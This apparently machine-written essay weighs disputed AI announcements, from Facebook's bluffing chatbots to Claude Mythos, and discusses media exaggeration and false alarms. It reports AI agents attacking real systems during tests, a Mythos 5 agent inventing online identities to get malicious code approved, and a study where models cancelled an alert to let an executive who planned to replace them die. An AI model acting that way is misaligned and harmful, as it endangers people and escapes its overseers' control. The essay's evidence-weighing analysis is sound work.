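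SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* treated the two companies' findings as independent. They were in one sense, because Claude's attacks were already in Anthropic's records before OpenAI's disclosure. But Anthropic looked for them because of that disclosure, which explains why the two reports came so close together.

Anthropic's incidents also had a shared cause, since all of them took place in tests built by one outside partner, Irregular. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Meta's disclosure a week later also involved an outside testing company's misconfiguration. The law firm Lowenstein judged that two disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but that the risk was no longer hypothetical, which was about right for the evidence at the end of July.

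Claude's attacks show that events like the reported break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happen at more than one company, though they can't confirm that break-in. A reader who started at 20% belief in that report should therefore start higher for the next one. The earliest of Claude's three attacks was in April, which counts against the claim that the July attack showed a wholly new ability. Claude relied on basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords, so an AI can get into real companies without unusual skill.

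Anthropic first said that people had made most of the mistakes that led to the attacks. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, because Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that its targets were simulated. It also listed several differences between its cases and OpenAI's, nearly all of them flattering to Anthropic. A reader who applied the Supreme Court's approach would have accepted the admission about human mistakes and been more cautious about the comparison with OpenAI.

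That caution would have been justified. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It had then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It also withdrew its milder reading of the first three incidents. It now thought that Claude had been biased towards concluding that the internet was fake, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

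Part of the evidence came from an experiment on Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the booby-trapped package. Researchers restarted it from points in the original transcript and edited what it could see to make the internet look more obviously real. The model became more likely to mention that it might cause real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when it saw unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. This supports the claim that a model's own choices can help cause such attacks, even when human error makes them possible. I give the correction more weight than the July account because it made Anthropic look worse.

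The search offers mixed support for the forecast of worse to come. OpenAI wasn't the only company whose tests could affect the real world. But when Anthropic re-created one of the scenarios, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that its newer models are safer. It also warned that those models did harm only after correctly stating that the test was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

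### Sceptics with something to sell

The same discount applies to people who profit from doubting AI. Fast Company's *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* points out that Yann LeCun, who calls language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence, has a start-up that raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 to pursue a different approach. The column adds that this isn't an accusation of dishonesty.

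LeCun's and Altman's financial interests have no bearing on how promising language models are. LeCun would lose money by changing his mind in public, but he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to build an alternative, so his opinion may well have led to his financial interest, not the reverse. The same could be true of Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI and now have a fortune tied to their view of AI's dangers.

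People without a stake in LeCun's company are better witnesses on this question. Fast Company cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. But the survey dates from March 2025, before much of the progress that would test their opinion. And neither LeCun's view nor theirs is evidence about whether agents broke into Hugging Face, since an AI can steal a password even if it isn't a step toward superintelligence.

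Writers who have built a reputation on dismissing hype have an interest too. A columnist might dismiss 95% of hollow alarms but also 90% of real ones. If this columnist calls an incident marketing, a reader who thought it had a 20% chance of being real should lower that only to about 19%, because the dismissal is almost no evidence. If the columnist concedes that the incident is real, the reader should move to 33%, because this columnist makes such concessions twice as often about real incidents as about hollow ones.

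For this reason, Karl Bode's concession that the attack on Hugging Face was real and autonomous is informative, and so is Buck Shlegeris's warning to people who share his fears not to overclaim.

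## How earlier disputed announcements turned out

Earlier announcements are the obvious source of numbers for a calculation with Bayes' rule. Since 2017, six famous announcements have set off the same kind of argument as the Hugging Face break-in. Enough time has passed to compare what people first claimed with what the evidence later supported.

### Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

In June 2017, researchers at Facebook published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about teaching chatbots to haggle. Two bots had to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each had its own values for the items, could not see the other's, and scored nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained the bots on several thousand human conversations, then had them practise on each other. When both bots kept learning during practice, their English drifted into repetitive strings of words, because the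 training did not reward good grammar. The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they let only one of the two keep learning during practice.

By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called this coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and said that changing an experiment's settings was nothing like shutting down an AI.

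Batra was right, and people still cite the story as an example of AI panic. But both the alarm and the debunking overshadowed a more interesting finding in the paper. Some bots had learned to pretend to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. Nobody had programmed them to bluff. They were only negotiating over imaginary hats, but they had learned to mislead because it worked. That is closer to what worried the investigators of the July 2026 attack than the bots' garbled English was.

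### GPT-2, 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence with several paragraphs of fluent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published a small version and withheld the full model. It called this an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce its work.

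The headlines left out those doubts and said the model might be too dangerous to release. Many researchers were irritated. Anima Anandkumar of Nvidia and Caltech accused OpenAI of spreading fear and making its results hard to reproduce. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University titled his blog post on the affair "OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues".

OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then two students at Brown University had built their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. When its partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the August version scored 6.72, so holding back the full model for those last months probably protected very few people.

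OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading but too worried about GPT-2, the model it had in 2019. Propagandists did start using machine-written text, but with later, stronger models. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed the accounts of five covert influence operations that were using its models. None of the operations seemed to have gained much of an audience. People who cite GPT-2 as proof that such warnings are empty usually mention only that OpenAI overestimated the model's danger.

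One of the authors of the GPT-2 paper was Dario Amodei. Seven years later, as head of Anthropic, he held back another model.

### The Air Force drone, 2023

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone. It earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could veto each strike. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from its objective. He said that when it was taught that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders.

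The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, published a summary, and within days the story spread around the world. Some headlines made it easy to think a real person had died. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

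This time the exaggeration came from the speaker, and the people who dismissed the story were right. A simulation would have been evidence of how an AI system behaves. A thought experiment can show that a badly designed reward might lead to disaster, but not that any real system would act that way.

Hamilton had not run the test he described. Better evidence came two years later, in June 2025, when Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on leading AI models from several companies. In one experiment, a fictional executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the alert that would have saved him. Anthropic had deliberately built an extreme scenario that left the models few other ways to reach their goals, so the result is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary use.

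### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, 2025

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his website lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "this is embarrassing", and Weil deleted his post.

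Finding forgotten proofs is useful, and GPT-5 had done it well. But critics who took the episode to mean that AI could not do original mathematics were soon proved wrong. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved Erdős problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous, but noted that similar results already existed. Later in 2026, AI proved much better-known conjectures.

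Weil had still announced a result that did not exist, and his critics caught the mistake within hours because Bloom knew the problems and could read the papers. Their argument was weaker when they used his mistake to draw conclusions about the limits of the technology, because a false announcement is poor evidence of what a model can't do.

### Anthropic's espionage report, 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude had carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded.

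Anthropic itself exaggerated Claude's request rate. It first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands in total, often several per second. Others made much stronger claims. Senator Chris Murphy warned that AI would "destroy us" if the government didn't make regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun told him he was being played by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

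Security specialists complained specifically that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files. Reports on intrusions normally include these, and other companies can then search for them in their own records. The researcher Kevin Beaumont thought the omission suggested that Anthropic didn't want outsiders to challenge its account.

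Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed the 80% to 90% figure, and it isn't clear what it measures. An attacker who picks the target and decides what to steal may make most of the important choices while carrying out very few of the actions. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had invented passwords and presented public information as secret. That admission makes the report more believable, because it makes Claude look less expert.

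Later accounts have treated the basic claim as credible. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report counts semi-autonomous attacks by states among real incidents, while the previous edition discussed the danger mostly as a hypothesis. This is weaker evidence if the report relied on Anthropic for the claim. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that most AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 still added to existing methods and did not run on their own. The campaign may well have happened as Anthropic described it, but attackers in general have not handed their work over to AI.

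### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Finding a vulnerability means spotting a flaw in a program. Exploiting it means building a working attack from it, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other.

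Anthropic said that Mythos had discovered thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares how well Mythos and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit software flaws. Opus had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages, and had turned them into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos turned the same flaws into working attacks 181 times. The researchers also ran both models on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash they could cause from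 1 to 5, where 5 meant full control of what the program did next. Opus reached level 3 once and never went higher, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten programs.

Readers had to take most of this on trust, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify", and they published cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing the document produces a different hash. When Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check whether it matches the hash from April. A match proves that Anthropic already had the report then, but not that the flaw in it is serious.

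The columnist Thomas Friedman went much further in the New York Times, writing that "Superintelligent A.I. is arriving faster than anticipated, at least in this area", and that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe", but it had not called Mythos superintelligent.

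### The case against the Mythos announcement

Gary Marcus responded the next day. His *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* argued that the test was easier than real life because a protective feature, sandboxing, was off, that open models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos could, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote. He still thought the demonstration showed that regulation and technical defences needed work. His *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* added that AI can do harm without being generally intelligent.

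In remarks republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objected that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. She added that keeping the model private suited the company's image and stopped experts from checking its claims. Henry Ajder, quoted alongside her, rejected the description "security theatre" and thought the claims looked substantial.

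The longest attack was Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, which argued that none of this was new. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown ones. On one well-known benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 66.6%, a gain Newport called solid incremental progress. He concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until outsiders had verified them.

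Marcus was right that the Firefox result overstated the threat to ordinary users, whose browsers have more layers of protection. But both models faced the same weakened target, so the jump from 2 to 181 was still evidence of improvement. Carlini and colleagues also described a separate browser attack in which Mythos got past the protections missing from the Firefox test.

The argument about small open models rested mainly on one experiment. The security company AISLE gave eight existing models code containing a flaw that Mythos had found in another operating system, FreeBSD, and all eight spotted it. A commenter on Newport's article pointed out that AISLE had shown the models the faulty function directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had started from the whole program. This made the flaw easier for the eight models to find. The commenter also noted that the head of Hugging Face, whom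 Newport had cited as further support, was only repeating AISLE's result.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has better evidence about open models. In its 2025 tests, they trailed the best closed models by six to ten months, and by February 2026 the gap was smaller. But AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This evidence supports Marcus's claim that such abilities tend to spread, but not his claim that open models already had them.

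Newport's benchmark figures also look different as failure rates. Opus failed on 33.4% of the tasks and Mythos on 16.9%, about half as many. Near the top of a scale, a large gain in ability can raise the score only modestly, because few problems are left to solve.

Rob Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, had made a video about Mythos that critics called alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered his own question with "I'm 50/50 on that." His position was more defensible than Friedman's or Newport's, given how little anyone outside Anthropic could check at the time.

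### Independent tests of how well Mythos attacks

AISI ran its own tests of Mythos and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's whole network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

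AISI had given Mythos access to the network at the start, and the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed AISI's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which is closer to Friedman's fears about infrastructure because it involves industrial equipment.

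After that failure, AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The simulated networks were still undefended. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had both beaten AISI's forecast of how fast such skills would grow, though AISI couldn't yet say whether this was a one-off jump or a faster trend.

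People disagreed partly because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence from June, found that some testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. People who said Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5 were often right about the version they had in mind.

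Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single score and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The stronger version of Mythos was about seven months ahead, so on the earlier trend a model this good would have arrived around November. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

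Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in building attacks, the skill that most of the benchmarks measure. Of the tests that contributed most to this result, Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others. AISI's simulations, which Anthropic did not run, also contributed. Marcus's claim that Mythos was only incrementally better therefore looks wrong for exploits. Anthropic's main concern had been the model's skill at turning flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

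AISI's July tests covered seven models, including Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5. During the tests, an agent invented online identities to get malicious code approved. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The result matters for the safety of AI agents, but it doesn't help settle how skilled Mythos Preview was in April.

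### Did Mythos find flaws that other tools would have missed?

The launch statement's first claim, that thousands of new flaws had been discovered, has been much harder to assess. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities made public across 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

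Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million worth of free use of Mythos, so they could have found more flaws by searching more, even if the model was no better at finding them. Epoch AI therefore left open how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought Mythos had more clearly improved at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws mattered. A direct test would give several models the same code and the same budget, but no available benchmark of that kind could still distinguish between the best models.

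The data-transfer program curl runs in phones, cars and televisions all over the world. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools, which led to between 200 and 300 repairs in less than a year. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that someone with access to the AI model Mythos used it to scan curl's code in May. The model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

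Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, concluded that the hype around Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He added that curl was one program and that Mythos might do better on others. He also praised AI tools in general as far better than the older kind. Curl was an unusually hard test because other tools had already removed the easier flaws, but it provided the comparison Khlaaf had requested, and the result was unflattering to Mythos.

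A single pass by Mythos missed flaws in curl that other people found within weeks. In June, the maintainers fixed 18 vulnerabilities, then the record for a single release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* attributes their discovery to a community effort that followed the Mythos scan.

In September, a new Anthropic service for scanning open-source code found a much worse flaw in curl, one that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that curl had published only two other flaws of such high severity since 2021, though he thought a successful attack unlikely. In November the service sent 45 more claimed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers accepted five. Anthropic doesn't say which model the service uses, so neither result is a test of Mythos Preview, but they do show how much one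 scan can differ from the next.

The November scan also shows why people can disagree so sharply about false positives, since a company and a critic could honestly quote very different figures from it. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened.

Anthropic supplied the error rates that Khlaaf had asked for in May. An update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated as serious. They found 90.6% were real and 62.4% were serious. If that 62.4% held for all 6,202 flaws the model had rated as serious, nearly 3,900 would be serious.

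The maintainers of the affected software have been more skeptical of the severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record of its disclosures about five months after the launch. Among the flaws that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's serious ratings. At that rate, up to about 3,500 of the 6,202 flaws would still count as serious. The claim of "thousands" would therefore still hold if the flaws that maintainers have rated so far are typical of the rest.

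Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, doubted Anthropic's figure for how many findings were real, because the record listed 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn and only 202 that maintainers had fixed. But 245 is about 9% of the 2,736 findings on the record, which is close to the false-positive rate Anthropic had reported. That share could rise, since most of the other findings were still waiting for a decision. Garrity's complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger, because Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws while its own record showed 202.

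Bruce Schneier, a security expert, found the lack of repairs suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. As one of his readers replied, nobody could say that so firmly without the data Schneier complained was missing.

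The slow repairs do little to show that the flaws were imaginary. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and Anthropic wrote that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers. Curl's maintainers were so overloaded that they refused all vulnerability reports throughout July.

Attackers seem to have used very few of the flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 126 published vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing and found that attackers had exploited one. He called the impact of AI-assisted discovery so far "real but modest". The low count is evidence against predictions of immediate chaos, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model publicly in April, because only defenders had it. In October Anthropic opened a later version,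 Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who pass its checks.

Newport advised readers to discount almost everything until outsiders had checked it. That advice would have kept them from being misled by Friedman's column and the inflated severity ratings. It would also have led them to ignore a real advance in the ability to build attacks, when the companies that needed to prepare had only weeks or months to do so. Anthropic had said in April which of its claims outsiders could not yet verify. The claims that included numbers and a comparison have held up best.

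### The six outcomes side by side

The table below can't show how often such announcements are wrong. Its six cases are famous because people fought over them, and whoever chose them already knew how they ended. The table omits announcements that proved accurate without a dispute and false alarms that everyone forgot. Replacing GPT-2 with Moltbook would make the record look worse. The cases also differ in kind, since Facebook's researchers had not warned of any danger and Weil was boasting about a success.

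| Case | The inflated version | What the dismissal got right or wrong | What later evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's chatbots, 2017 | Facebook shut down an AI that had invented a language | Right about the shutdown, but overlooked the bluffing | A routine change to an experiment |
| GPT-2, 2019 | The model was too dangerous to release | Mostly right about GPT-2, wrong if applied to later models | Little known misuse of GPT-2; propagandists used its successors |
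| Air Force drone, 2023 | A drone killed its operator in a test | Right | No simulation took place |
| GPT-5 and Erdős, 2025 | GPT-5 had solved ten open problems | Right about the post, wrong about what AI would soon do | GPT-5 had found existing solutions; AI produced original proofs in 2026 |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | AI attacks had made human hackers unnecessary | Right that the evidence was thin, unproven that the report was false | A credible campaign, with no public check on how much Claude did alone |
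| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Superintelligent hacking had arrived | Right about severity ratings, wrong that the model was only slightly better | A clear jump in building attacks and an uncertain gain in finding flaws |

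## What news coverage and repeated alarms do to public belief

In four of those six cases, the most exaggerated version came from people retelling the story, not from whoever announced it. For example, people remembered OpenAI's false alarm about GPT-2 as firmer than it was. Readers who hear a hedged claim retold as a firm one may therefore misjudge the next warning too.

### How a report loses its uncertainty

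Reporters covering an AI incident usually have to start from the company's account, because the company holds the logs. News about AI relied on industry long before there were reports of escaped agents. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford University, examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% dealt with a company's product, announcement or initiative. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. In *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (2024), Nielsen still thought that coverage "tends to be led by industry sources" and often took their claims at face value.

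The count is old, and reporters have less reason to look for a second source on a product launch than on a break-in. In July 2026, Reuters found within days several people willing to contradict OpenAI.

Exaggeration often starts in the press release. For a 2014 paper in the BMJ, a medical journal, Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University compared 462 press releases on health research from leading British universities with the research itself and the news stories that followed. When a press release overstated what the research had shown about cause and effect, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate on this point. They also found little sign that exaggerated press releases won more coverage, which counts a little against the idea that companies have to exaggerate to get attention. The study looked at universities rather than AI companies,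 though, and reporters can add drama themselves, as Reuters did with "went rogue".

Headlines have little room for qualifications. Ullrich Ecker and colleagues reported in 2014 that a slightly misleading headline changed what people remembered and concluded from an article, even when the text was accurate and they had read all of it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), published in June, describes a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline presents this low ranking as indifference, but a voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care a great deal about AI.

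Corrections come late and don't work well. In experiments from 1994, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that a cupboard had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when explaining the fire. They did this much less when the correction also gave another cause.

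METR's August report corrected the story of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Because it offered another motive, it had a better chance of replacing the first story than a simple denial would have. But it came five weeks later and was long and technical.

Social media also rewards strong reactions. In a 2021 paper, William Brady and colleagues at Yale analyzed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. Users whose angry posts had won unusually many likes and shares tended to express more outrage later. The researchers measured outrage, not certainty, so this is only indirect evidence about firm verdicts. But it suggests that someone who gets a thousand likes for writing "this is marketing" might be quicker to write it again, while someone who writes that the facts are not yet known gets little encouragement.

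### Does human-like language mislead readers?

A reporter's choice of verbs can also remove doubt. A reporter who writes that a model "wanted" or "decided" something takes a side on what goes on inside it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of news articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 people who work with AI. They found an ongoing debate over whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a mind, and they warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people rely on a familiar picture.

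Parmy Olson and other critics believe that describing AI in human-like language distorts what the public thinks. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 people in the United States. Four groups read seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Two groups read about language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. For each subject, one group read a version with human-like language and the other read the same content without it. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

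Everyone answered questions before and after reading. The questions covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how well safety tests work, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues built 13 measures from the answers and compared how much each shifted in the two versions.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. With both subjects combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was unclear on the last. The evidence for language models alone was weaker. It favoured no effect on seven measures, including how much people blamed the developer, and weakly favoured an effect on one. It was inconclusive on the other five, including how much people blamed the AI and whether they expected humans to lose control.

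A fifth group of 97 people did change their views after reading articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They thought AI was worse for society than they had before, and they had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of such evidence as a Bayes factor, the ratio that multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule. The answers about society were about 147,000 times as likely if the reading had changed people's views as if it hadn't. The result about testing is less certain because the questions about it were different before and after the reading. The number of people who expected humans to lose control of AI didn't clearly change.

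The content of an article therefore seems to matter more than its verbs, at least straight after a single reading. Hou and colleagues say that small effects could still build up over years. Their articles were neutral explanations in which nobody had done anything wrong, so the experiment did not test the complaint that "went rogue" shifts the blame from OpenAI to its model. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups otherwise identical accounts of the break-in, one saying that the model went rogue and the other that OpenAI lost control of a test, and ask each group who should pay for the damage.

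### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Buck Shlegeris worried in July that people who overclaimed about the break-in would look foolish later. He was describing a form of the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to warnings after earlier ones prove false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his laboratory, he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time.

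Tornado warnings are a harder test, because people who ignore one can die. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) analysed tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after allowing for other differences between areas. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the gap between a typical area and one with noticeably more false alarms, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

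Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Later researchers asked people directly and got conflicting answers. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But people's beliefs about how often local warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate, so it isn't clear how the false alarms could have discouraged them from acting.

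JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) found, in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, that a county's actual false-alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether its residents took shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings were false alarms, yet people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

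An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) may explain part of the disagreement. Volunteers decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but modestly lowering the rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast led people to follow the advice more often and make better decisions.

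If that holds for AI, a warning that states its uncertainty should stay more credible after a year without incidents than one that doesn't. If people are told there is a 30% chance of an attack and none comes, the warning was not a false alarm. But headlines tend to leave out the probability.

### Why an AI warning rarely proves false

A tornado warning covers a particular area and usually expires within an hour, so people soon know whether a tornado came. Warnings about AI can seldom be proved wrong by a set date. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but people being alive in 2031 would not show that he was wrong about what could have happened.

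Even a warning that gives a probability and a time frame is hard to refute. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction over ten years is equally likely to be 10%, as Evan Hubinger believes, or 1%. If ten years pass safely, their confidence in the 10% figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because a safe decade was likely under both estimates. People who dismiss Hubinger's warning as a false alarm after two or three quiet years have much less evidence than they think.

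Without an agreed standard for when a warning has failed, people judge for themselves. They can count the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm or as a good forecast, depending on whether they are thinking of the model itself or its successors. Trainor and colleagues found that people also differ over what counts as a false alarm for a tornado, but AI leaves far more room for disagreement.

In the United States, tornado warnings come from one public agency that has nothing to sell, while warnings about AI come from rival companies, campaigners, former employees and columnists. Nobody has measured whether an unfounded warning from one of these sources makes people doubt the others. People can also do less in response to an AI warning. Someone who hears a tornado warning can go down to the cellar in a few minutes and is safer for it. A voter who takes an AI warning seriously can mostly just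 support a law, which takes little effort but doesn't make that voter noticeably safer.

Breznitz's result therefore applies better to people who get the same alarm every day. Engineers who watch a monitoring tool at an AI company quickly learn whether an alert was real, and they can become used to false ones. The tornado studies suggest that the wider public may be more forgiving than Shlegeris feared, but they can't show how people respond to warnings about something nobody has seen.

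### What people learn from a near miss

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by chance, did not. Near misses often make people less careful, even though they should make them more careful. In a 2008 paper, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, some of them from NASA, to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager who had avoided failure by luck much closer to one who had succeeded than to one who had failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses took bigger risks than people who did not.

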